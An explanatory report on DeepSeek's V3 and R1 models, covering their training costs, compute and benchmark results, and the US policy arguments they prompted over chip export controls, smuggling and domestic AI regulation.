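# DeepSeek's 2025 models and the arguments over chip export controls and domestic AI rules

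## What DeepSeek released and which rules were in force

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that began in May 2023 as a spinoff of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. It released the language model DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, which it built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Both models came close to the best American ones on standard tests. According to *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (Ball, 2025), DeepSeek put the cost of computing time for V3's training at under $6 million, while American frontier models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

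The releases started an argument in the United States about chip controls and domestic AI rules. Chip controls are export rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, and the tools to make them, to China and some other countries. Domestic AI rules are the duties that federal or state law places on developers in the United States, such as reporting or safety testing. People disagreed about what DeepSeek meant for these policies, but they mostly argued from the same facts about the two models.

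### V3 and the price of its training run

V3 is a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has a "mixture of experts" design, in which much of the network consists of many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek (2024) announced at the release that V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) for any given token.

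The design greatly reduces the computation needed for training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, estimates that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that uses all of its parameters on every token, takes 2,448 billion. Even a conventional model with 72 billion parameters, about a ninth of V3's size, takes 394 billion.

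The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the famous cost figure of $5.576 million. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that the American company Nvidia made for the Chinese market to fall just within the export limits of the time. DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one such chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

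| Stage of training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (instruction following and preferences) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

That equals about 57 days with all 2,048 chips running. In *deepseek v3*, a note on the release, software developer Simon Willison compared the total with the 30.84 million GPU-hours Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many for a similar amount of text.

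The $5.576 million is a final-run cost, the price of the computing time for the run that produced the released model. DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and trial runs from this figure, which also omits salaries and the purchase of the chips, so the company's total spending was far larger. Greg Allen, in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, said the figure also omitted post-training, but DeepSeek's table includes it, at only $10,000.

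### How much computation V3 took

Laws that regulate AI models by size usually measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A standard rule of thumb gives a good estimate for V3:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

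The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token in training. To make its prediction, the model multiplies each of these parameters by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The 37 billion is the number of parameters active on each token. Using the full 671 billion would make the result about 18 times too high, because it would count parameters in experts that aren't used for that token. The 14.8 trillion is the number of tokens in the pre-training text.

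The GPU-hours provide a check on this. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, gives some 330 trillion operations per second per chip. An H800 can perform at most about 989 trillion per second in the 16-bit number format usual for such comparisons. A third of the peak is an ordinary rate for a large training run, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

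Zhao and colleagues later published measurements from the cluster that closely match DeepSeek's reported pre-training time. Their figure of 250 billion operations per token is a little above the 222 billion implied by the rule of thumb, probably because the rule leaves out the arithmetic for comparing each token with earlier ones. That figure would put pre-training at 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Divided by the pre-training hours alone, this is about 386 trillion operations per second per chip, and the engineers measured 385 trillion. At their measured speed of 273 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the number in DeepSeek's table.

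Anyone can confirm the parameter count, because DeepSeek published the model. The token count and chip-hours are known only from the company's own reporting. The three figures fit together, so DeepSeek probably didn't crudely understate the computing used in the final training run, which would have required falsifying several linked numbers consistently. This doesn't show what other chips DeepSeek owned or what it spent on experiments.

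### R1 and what reinforcement learning added

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it was trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI introduced the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 but did not document its method in detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described a fairly simple method for training one.

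They began with the version of V3 that had been through pre-training only, and gave it questions whose answers a program can check: mathematics problems with a known result, or programming tasks that come with tests. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A rule gave each attempt a reward for a correct final answer, and a further one for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The training program then scored every attempt against the others in its group:

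A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It limits each adjustment so that the model doesn't change too much at once, then moves on to new questions. Comparing attempts within a group also saves computation, because the usual method needs a second large model to estimate how good each attempt is.

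DeepSeek first used this procedure to train R1-Zero, giving it no human examples of reasoning at this stage. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked and corrected earlier steps. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on several thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on about 800,000 selected samples.

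Training R1 cost far less than training V3. Guo and colleagues counted 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed $2 an hour. About $202,000 of that was for R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1 and $10,000 for preparing data. The total adds about 5% to V3's hours and again leaves out preliminary experiments, which DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on older A100 chips. The figure appeared only in a later revision of the paper. In January 2025 nobody outside the company knew what R1 had cost, and much of the press gave V3's price instead. Meyer (2025) did so in the Fortune article *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, and also misdated R1's release to December.

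### Standing against American models

Guo and colleagues compared both models with American ones. The AIME benchmark tests mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and Codeforces tests competitive programming. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software faults to repair, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Test | V3 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | R1 | o1 (OpenAI) |
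|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, % | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces, rating | 1134 | 759 | 717 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified, % | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA, % | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

V3 performed about as well as the two American models that did not use long reasoning. It was better at mathematics but worse than Claude at science and software repair. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and came close to it in programming contests, but clearly trailed it on factual knowledge. DeepSeek ran most of these tests itself, but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty accessing that model from mainland China. DeepSeek filtered its training data to remove text that copied test questions, but concedes that the filter cannot catch paraphrases.

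On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, an independent site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The ranking corrected for the length and formatting of answers.

How far DeepSeek trailed the Americans depends on the comparison used. Ball called R1 the first model to match o1 publicly, before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did so, which suggests a gap of about four months from o1's first showing. Allen judged DeepSeek's January models comparable to the best American ones of summer 2024. By then, OpenAI had also announced but not released o1's successor, o3.

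### Open weights

V3 and R1 are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their trained parameters (the "weights"), run the models on their own machines and modify them. They are not fully open, because DeepSeek did not publish its training data. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that V3's licence prohibited military applications and some other uses. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, a standard software licence with almost no conditions, and expressly invited others to build commercial products on it (DeepSeek, 2025).

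DeepSeek published six smaller models alongside R1. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek started with open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, and the smallest distilled model could run on a laptop. Ball thought it very likely that DeepSeek had trained V3 on outputs from OpenAI's models, because V3 often identified itself as one of them. Guo and colleagues wrote that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, but denied deliberately adding synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training.

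DeepSeek also offered R1 over the internet for $2.19 per million output tokens, which by Ball's comparison was one twenty-seventh of the price of o1.

### The reaction of 27 January 2025

V3's training cost had been public for a month, but markets did not react until the week after R1's release. By 26 January DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded on Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, and on Monday 27 January investors sold technology shares heavily. Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to that time. American stocks as a whole lost more than $1 trillion, Meyer reported.

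Investors sold because they thought cheap training would mean lower chip sales and less reward for whoever pays to be first. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Meyer that investors now believed a "fast follower" could capture many of the gains at a fraction of the cost. He added that nobody yet knew whether this was true.

A week into his second term, President Donald Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries". He also welcomed the prospect of getting the same result for less money, although days earlier he had announced Stargate, a privately funded plan to build $500 billion of AI data centers. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the race would be very competitive and the United States could not be complacent.

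Allen thought DeepSeek received more attention than its technical achievement warranted. Some of its efficiency methods were new, but American companies already knew others and had kept them private, and the public assumed DeepSeek had invented them all. He also pointed out that people who used only free chatbots had never before seen a model write out its reasoning, and that they clearly enjoyed it.

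### The rules in January 2025

The United States introduced its first broad chip controls on 7 October 2022. They barred the sale to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips. According to Allen, officials expected Chinese buyers to resort to a chip from 2017 and thought Nvidia would need years to design a new one for China. Instead, Nvidia altered finished A100 chips, blowing fuses to slow the interconnect without reducing processing power, and sold them legally as the A800.

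The H800 is the corresponding version of the H100, the chip that American laboratories most commonly used. According to Zhao and colleagues, the links between H800 chips in the same server run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, and the H800 is also slower at high-precision arithmetic, which matters little for training language models. In October 2023 the government rewrote the limits to cover the A800 and H800, after a year in which Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits, and could still sell it to China when R1 appeared.

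In its last days, the Biden administration extended chip export controls with the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. The framework limited how many advanced American chips most countries could import, partly to close indirect routes into China. It had already been issued when R1 appeared, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May.

Other rules applied to the models themselves. Two of them used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model's developer has additional duties. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, of October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it places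 extra duties on the developers of models in that category. The Act became law in 2024, but these duties did not apply until August 2025. Training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. R1's additional training was far too small to bring the total above either threshold.

With the executive order gone, no general federal law in the United States governed the development of such models. However, Ball cited forecasts of up to a thousand AI bills in state legislatures during 2025, and Colorado had already passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, due to take effect in 2026.

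### The four lessons

Supporters of chip controls concluded that the government should tighten them, because DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that a flaw in the 2022 rules let through. Opponents concluded that it should drop them, because a Chinese company had nearly caught up despite the controls and the chip shortage may even have pushed it to innovate. Sacks and others argued that the United States should lighten its domestic AI rules and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's, since in their view such rules held American companies back while Chinese rivals faced nothing similar. Critics of compute thresholds concluded that governments should stop using training compute to decide which models to regulate, because V3 had come close to the frontier while staying well below every threshold lawmakers had set.

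## The case that DeepSeek calls for tighter chip controls

In late January 2025, days after Nvidia's shares fell, Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made chip controls more important than before. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Other supporters of the controls had their own reasons, and some disagreed with him about how much the controls could achieve.

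### Cheaper training and the demand for chips

Amodei started from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers use more computation to train them. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

Better methods make every point on this curve cheaper. If a developer learns to train twice as efficiently, a model that solves 60% of the tasks costs $50 million instead of $100 million. The developer can save the difference or spend the full $100 million on a model that, by these figures, solves about 66%. Amodei thought companies would almost always choose the better model, because more capable systems are worth so much more, and would therefore keep buying as many chips as they could afford. He guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year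 and thought V3's training cost roughly fit that trend.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) compares chips with oil. If Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times farther on the same petrol, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. The think tank expected efficient training to make large stocks of chips more valuable too.

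Amodei also didn't expect efficiency to cancel an American lead in chips. By his figures, a company with ten times its rival's computing power solves 20 percentage points more of the tasks. If both adopt DeepSeek's published methods, both improve by the same amount and the gap remains. But the company that is behind still becomes more capable, and some capabilities matter once a company reaches them, however far ahead the leader is. Miles Brundage, who had worked at OpenAI, supported tighter controls in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* but warned that even second place in AI would give China very powerful military and economic capabilities. At OpenAI, he had seen competitors match each advance within a few years at most, and usually within months.

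### Thousands of chips or millions

Amodei expected AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have enough chips by then, but thought China would have enough only if it could get around the controls, because he did not expect Chinese-made chips to compete with American ones any time soon.

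DeepSeek's own stock was much smaller. The semiconductor consultancy SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s). DeepSeek had not confirmed this. Amodei put their cost at around $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, a million chips would cost $20 billion. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to move. In his view, the controls were never meant to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips.

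Reports of smuggling are consistent with this. On 8 April 2025 Allen told a House subcommittee that journalists from The Information had interviewed members of eight H100 smuggling networks the year before. Each network provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. The total is at least $800 million, which would buy 40,000 chips at Amodei's price and fewer at black-market prices. Journalists find only some of the networks, so the true number could be much higher, but it would have to be 25 times higher to reach a million. Smugglers were also getting better at deceiving inspectors. Some copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines for inspectors to see.

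Amodei argued that if China obtains millions of chips, it and the United States will both have AI that greatly speeds up science and technology, a world he called "bipolar". He feared that China would then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China can't get the chips, only the United States and its allies will have such AI, making the world "unipolar", at least for a time. That lead might last, since AI can help build better AI. He called well-enforced export controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips".

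The most doubtful part of Amodei's forecast concerns China's own chip production. Allen considered it a greater challenge to the United States than DeepSeek. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, expected to process 50,000 silicon wafers a month with its 7-nanometre technology by the end of 2025. If it used them all for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make millions a year. Allen thought this unlikely, because Huawei also needs that capacity for phones and other equipment, and SMIC has other customers. The Ascend chips also lacked good software. Still, banning Nvidia chip sales can't prevent this growth, so Amodei's argument depends just as much on controlling the tools SMIC uses.

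Brundage rejected the unipolar outcome almost entirely. He thought China was so far along in chip manufacturing, and so committed to AI, that only a ruinous war could stop it. He thought the controls could give the United States better models and the capacity to serve more users, but not a monopoly. He made a partial exception in case AI systems begin to do AI research themselves, since the country with more computing power might then build dramatically better models.

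### Chips for running models

Amodei mostly discussed the chips needed to train a model. Reasoning models such as R1 also increase demand for inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model, because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Brundage suspected this was why DeepSeek had trouble serving its millions of new users in January.

Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim added in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that a company short of inference chips also falls behind in development, because developers run their existing models to produce training data for the next ones. It can also try fewer experiments, and most experiments fail.

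This made the H20 the main target for new restrictions. Lin and Heim calculated that it performs arithmetic 6.7 times more slowly than the H100, which makes it a poor chip for training. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s in 57 days. The same number of H20s, working at the same fraction of their peak speed, would have taken just over a year. The H20 is better suited to inference because it has fast memory. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. In December 2024 the United States stopped exports of such memory to China as a separate component, but Nvidia could still sell it there inside an H20.

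In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, Amodei suggested that H20s might have helped with R1's reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts. DeepSeek later reported that it had used H800s for that stage.

Ball thought nobody should have expected the controls to stop one Chinese company from reaching a particular test score. Distillation alone makes that unrealistic, because it produces good small models cheaply. He described the aim as denying China "an AI computing ecosystem". He argued that countries gain economic and military strength from AI by running models for millions or billions of people, which takes many more chips than training one good model.

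If Ball is right, R1's test scores are little evidence of whether the controls work. A better test would be whether Chinese companies can serve their models to everyone who wants them. DeepSeek's overloaded app is weak evidence that they can't, since a sudden rush of users might overwhelm any small company.

### Leverage, and what DeepSeek's founder said

At the same hearing as Allen, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation, argued that DeepSeek's dependence on American technology gave the government leverage. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025) pointed to DeepSeek's Nvidia chips and to the transformer, the network design that Google researchers invented and that V3 uses. Google published that design in 2017, so of the two, Washington can still withhold only the chips.

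Fist quoted a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as proof that withholding chips hurts, and several other supporters of controls used the same remark. In July 2024, half a year before R1, a Chinese business publication asked Liang whether he planned to raise money. He replied, in ChinaTalk's English translation, that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to model design and training methods and the other to less efficient use of data.

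Liang was comparing chips with money, but the Americans who quoted him sometimes claimed more. According to Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *Transcript*, Allen told the hearing that Liang had also ranked export controls above finding talented staff, and Fist said that access to American chips was the only thing holding DeepSeek back. But Liang's answer did not mention talent, and elsewhere in the interview he said that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people.

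Two years later Liang apparently came closer to the American version. According to leaked minutes of an investor meeting, which Zhang reported on in July 2026 in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he attributed all the differences in talent, model capabilities and applications to differences in computing power. Neither he nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were genuine. If they are, they also support the claims of smuggling, at least for 2026, because in a passage quoted in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

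### Late rules and loopholes

Supporters also blamed DeepSeek's success on how the government had written and enforced the rules. Their main example was the H800. The October 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded its limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, so Nvidia could keep the chip's full processing power and reduce only its interconnect speed.

Allen explained that Nvidia could do this much faster than officials expected because it already had a way to alter a finished chip by blowing fuses. It had this method because it builds redundancy into its chips so it can still sell those with manufacturing defects.

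Slow connections hamper training because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but engineers can design around this. Amodei told ChinaTalk that his company had noticed this "quite early". DeepSeek did it very thoroughly, and Allen cited this as evidence that the company had used H800s, since many of its methods make most sense on chips with slow connections. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) supports him, calculating that DeepSeek's methods could reach the reported efficiency on H800s. The paper found no technical evidence that the company had evaded the controls, but could not confirm which chips it had used.

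Former officials told Allen that the Biden administration knew by December 2022 that the rule wasn't working, yet legal sales continued until October 2023.

Delays and gaps also weakened other controls:

- Reports of a coming ban on high-bandwidth memory appeared in July 2024, but the ban took effect only in December. Allen said Huawei used the time to build up a stock that would last for years.
- The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made at least several hundred thousand restricted chip dies for Huawei, which ordered them through shell companies. A rule of January 2025 tightened the checks on such customers.
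- Two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, legally bought American chipmaking tools after promising to make only older kinds of chip. Allen's sources said that they had bought more than they could use and sold the surplus to SMIC in late 2024 and early 2025.

This history supports the claim that V3 didn't test a working export control, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that officials had meant to block. But the history doesn't show that better rules would have stayed effective, because Chinese buyers kept finding new gaps while officials closed old ones.

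The Foundation for American Innovation argued that the controls needed more time to work. The 2023 rule set its limit at roughly the level of the H100, and that limit would stay in place while American chips improved. A new generation takes two to three years to develop and deliver, and Nvidia had only just begun to ship the one after Hopper. Chinese companies would fall further behind as their older chips wore out. This prediction was reasonable, but in January 2025 its supporters had no results to cite.

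Supporters disagreed about whether the chip shortage had made DeepSeek more inventive. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for its innovations. The foundation accepted that DeepSeek had to look for ways to get more out of its hardware, but doubted that anyone would advise OpenAI or Meta to give up 90% of their computing power for the same benefit. Lin and Heim added that if scarcity produced better AI, startups with few chips would lead the field.

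### What supporters asked for

Most supporters wanted to ban the H20 and give more money to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. According to Allen, the bureau's budget had fallen in real terms since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, even as its work became much harder. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, said he was "thrilled to empower BIS".

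The longest list of demands came from the leaders of the House Select Committee on China, a Republican and a Democrat, who published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April 2025. They accused the company of sending Americans' data to China and censoring answers, and said it had very probably distilled American models in breach of their owners' terms. They also repeated the SemiAnalysis estimate of 60,000 chips, including 10,000 older A100s.

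The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), suggests that DeepSeek may have obtained these 60,000 chips by circumventing the controls. This is unlikely for most of them. DeepSeek's parent had acquired the A100s before the controls began, and Nvidia could legally sell H800s until October 2023 and H20s until the month of the press release, when the government began to require a licence for them. Of the chips the committee counted, only the 10,000 H100s must have reached DeepSeek illegally, if it had them.

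The committee also suspected that Chinese buyers were getting chips through Singapore. The Foundation for American Innovation had already taken Singapore's 22% share of Nvidia's projected revenue as a sign that Chinese companies were using chips there over the internet. But the committee found in Nvidia's filings that chips shipped to Singapore brought in less than 2% of revenue, so the 22% figure doesn't show where the chips ended up. Singapore's authorities provided better evidence when they charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

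| Demand | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Ban exports of the H20 to China | Amodei, RAND, Foundation for American Innovation, House Select Committee on China |
| Give BIS more money, staff or technology | Allen, Brundage, RAND, Foundation for American Innovation, House Select Committee on China |
| Restrict Chinese use of American chips over the internet | Foundation for American Innovation, House Select Committee on China |
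| Verify where chips are, and encourage whistleblowers | Foundation for American Innovation, House Select Committee on China |
| Extend controls on chipmaking tools, with Japan and the Netherlands | House Select Committee on China |
| Bar federal agencies from buying Chinese AI models | House Select Committee on China |

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wanted to go much further. On 29 January 2025 he introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. His bill would ban all imports of AI technology from China and all exports of it to China, starting 180 days after becoming law. It defines AI technology as anything that "could be used to contribute" to AI capabilities, and its examples include hard drives and operating systems.

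The bill would also prohibit Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese universities and companies, and from sending AI research directly to China or receiving it from there. Violators could face fines of $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual. The ban on investment is narrower and applies to Chinese AI companies that help the military, develop surveillance or have a part in human rights abuses. Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could damage American technical leadership instead of protecting it.

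### Safety advocates and China hawks

People with quite different aims supported these proposals. Hawley and the Select Committee saw China mainly as an adversary. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), a statement from his office, Hawley said that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States". John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, called DeepSeek a weapon of the Chinese Communist Party.

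Amodei shared some of these fears, and had written an article in favour of controls with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. He also made a safety argument to ChinaTalk. If the United States and China are level, neither can slow down to make its systems safe without risking falling behind. If the United States is two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on safety. He accepted that American safety laws could let China pull ahead, and hoped that chip controls would give the United States a big enough lead to allow for such laws. He admitted that this might not work.

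A lead over China would only give American companies the chance to spend time on safety, because they also race one another and could use the extra time to build faster. Amodei answered that a single law can bind all American companies, while no authority can bind both the United States and China. His safety argument therefore depends on domestic AI rules as well as export controls.

Brundage, another supporter of the controls who had safety concerns, wanted the United States and China to cooperate on measuring dangerous capabilities and to share what they learn about keeping AI under human control. Amodei doubted that much cooperation was possible but said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Hawley's bill would make it illegal for an American to send DeepSeek research on those methods.

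Some supporters of the chip controls belonged to neither group. Ball wanted to keep the controls but opposed many of the AI bills in state legislatures. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that governments could no longer make AI safe by licensing model releases, because hundreds of open models as good as 2024's would soon appear anyway.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the controls. Amodei now counted DeepSeek among the few companies that could build models at or near the frontier, and he said Anthropic's main competitors were companies with strong models, whether or not they published the weights. Rules that keep DeepSeek short of chips help Anthropic compete. They may also lower its computing costs, since the foundation expected American companies to pay more for chips if China could buy them freely. Amodei denied that the controls were a way to "duck the competition".

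His commercial interest is a good reason to be cautious about his claims that outsiders can't check. For example, he said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but declined to give the exact figure. His argument about chips doesn't depend on that number, and Allen, Ball and Brundage, who had no AI company of their own to protect, also supported the controls.

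## The case that DeepSeek shows chip controls failing

Nvidia, which loses sales under the chip controls, became their most prominent opponent. It argued that the United States would gain more by selling chips to China and keeping the country dependent on them. Economists and think tanks also took DeepSeek's success as evidence against the controls. Some argued that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had nearly matched the best American models. Others thought they had backfired by making Chinese engineers more efficient and giving China more reason to build its own chips.

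### A near-frontier model despite the controls

Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a short case against the controls, *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). According to the article, a central goal of the controls was to impede China's progress on AI, yet they had been in force for more than two years when R1 came close to o1. Brookings also pointed to two older weaknesses in the controls, since Chinese buyers could get restricted chips on a large black market or use chips in other countries over the internet.

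Supporters of the controls reply that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which a badly written export rule had allowed. But a critic can fairly count bad rules against the policy. Officials took a year to fix that rule, and a government regulating such fast-changing products will probably make similar mistakes.

Even a perfect rule might not have stopped V3, because DeepSeek needed only 2,048 chips. At the $20,000 per chip that Amodei assumed, those chips would cost about $41 million. Allen described smuggling networks to Congress, and there was evidence that each had made deals worth more than twice that.

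Allen saw "some merit" in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI. He rejected a second claim, often made alongside it, that high-performance AI doesn't need huge numbers of advanced chips. The American Action Forum, another Washington think tank, came close to this second claim when it wrote that AI development does not depend solely on the most powerful chips. DeepSeek is weak evidence for the second claim, because the H800s it used were advanced enough for the United States to ban.

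The most direct reply is Ball's distinction between stopping one model and limiting a whole industry, which needs far more chips. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that the controls can't keep every Chinese company away from the frontier. It is much weaker evidence about whether the controls limit how many such companies China can have, or how widely China can use their models.

Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft give Brookings unrestricted donations, which Brookings says did not influence the article. It isn't obvious which policy would suit these donors, because they compete with Chinese AI companies but also operate data centers abroad, where the Diffusion Framework would have limited the supply of chips.

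### Shortages, efficiency and Chinese chips

The Brookings article's main argument was that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because "scarcity fosters innovation". Companies with plenty of computing power feel little pressure to use it efficiently, but DeepSeek's engineers knew they couldn't succeed by adding more of the best chips, so they looked for cheaper ways to train. The article predicted that other Chinese companies would do the same.

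The article also said China would inevitably learn to make leading-edge chips. China would then have both plenty of computing power and the efficient methods it had developed when computing power was scarce. On this view, the controls hold China back for some years but leave it stronger afterwards.

The economist Barry Eichengreen (2025) also thought that China developing its own technology faster was a more serious threat than its immediate retaliation. China had retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need.

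The controls could strengthen Chinese chipmakers by sending them more customers. A Chinese AI company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to choose a Huawei chip with poor software. If it can't, it buys from Huawei, and its money and engineers help Huawei improve the next chip. Better Huawei chips make American ones less valuable to China, so Washington gains less by withholding them.

This argument is hard to combine with the claim that the controls simply failed, because it attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to a chip shortage, which would mean the controls did restrict its supply. A critic can hold both views only by arguing that the controls reduced DeepSeek's supply of chips but not the quality of its models.

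Supporters of the controls had another explanation for DeepSeek's efficiency. Allen traced some of its methods to its parent, High-Flyer. Trading firms that use machine learning routinely design unorthodox data centers to gain speed, so DeepSeek's engineers may have been skilled at this kind of work, and used to doing it, before chips became scarce.

The Chinese government wants Chinese-made chips whether or not Americans will sell theirs. By the end of 2026 it was trying to do without American chips even though Washington had approved some sales. The controls may therefore have sped up an effort that China would have made anyway. If so, critics need to show that the speedup outweighs the computing power China goes without in the meantime.

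### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made the main commercial argument against the controls. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, Huang and his allies argue that tighter controls would only make China self-reliant sooner, and that the United States would miss a chance to keep China dependent on American computing power.

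The dependence comes largely from software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools that works only on Nvidia hardware. The more code a company writes with CUDA, the harder it is to switch to Huawei's chips. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, their open-weight models will tend to run best on American chips, which gives users in other countries a reason to buy those chips. In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that the controls had been a failure, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

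DeepSeek gave this argument some support. A later Brookings article reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy H20s after DeepSeek's release, so China's most successful model had increased demand for an American chip. Fist, however, had used China's dependence on American chips to argue for controls.

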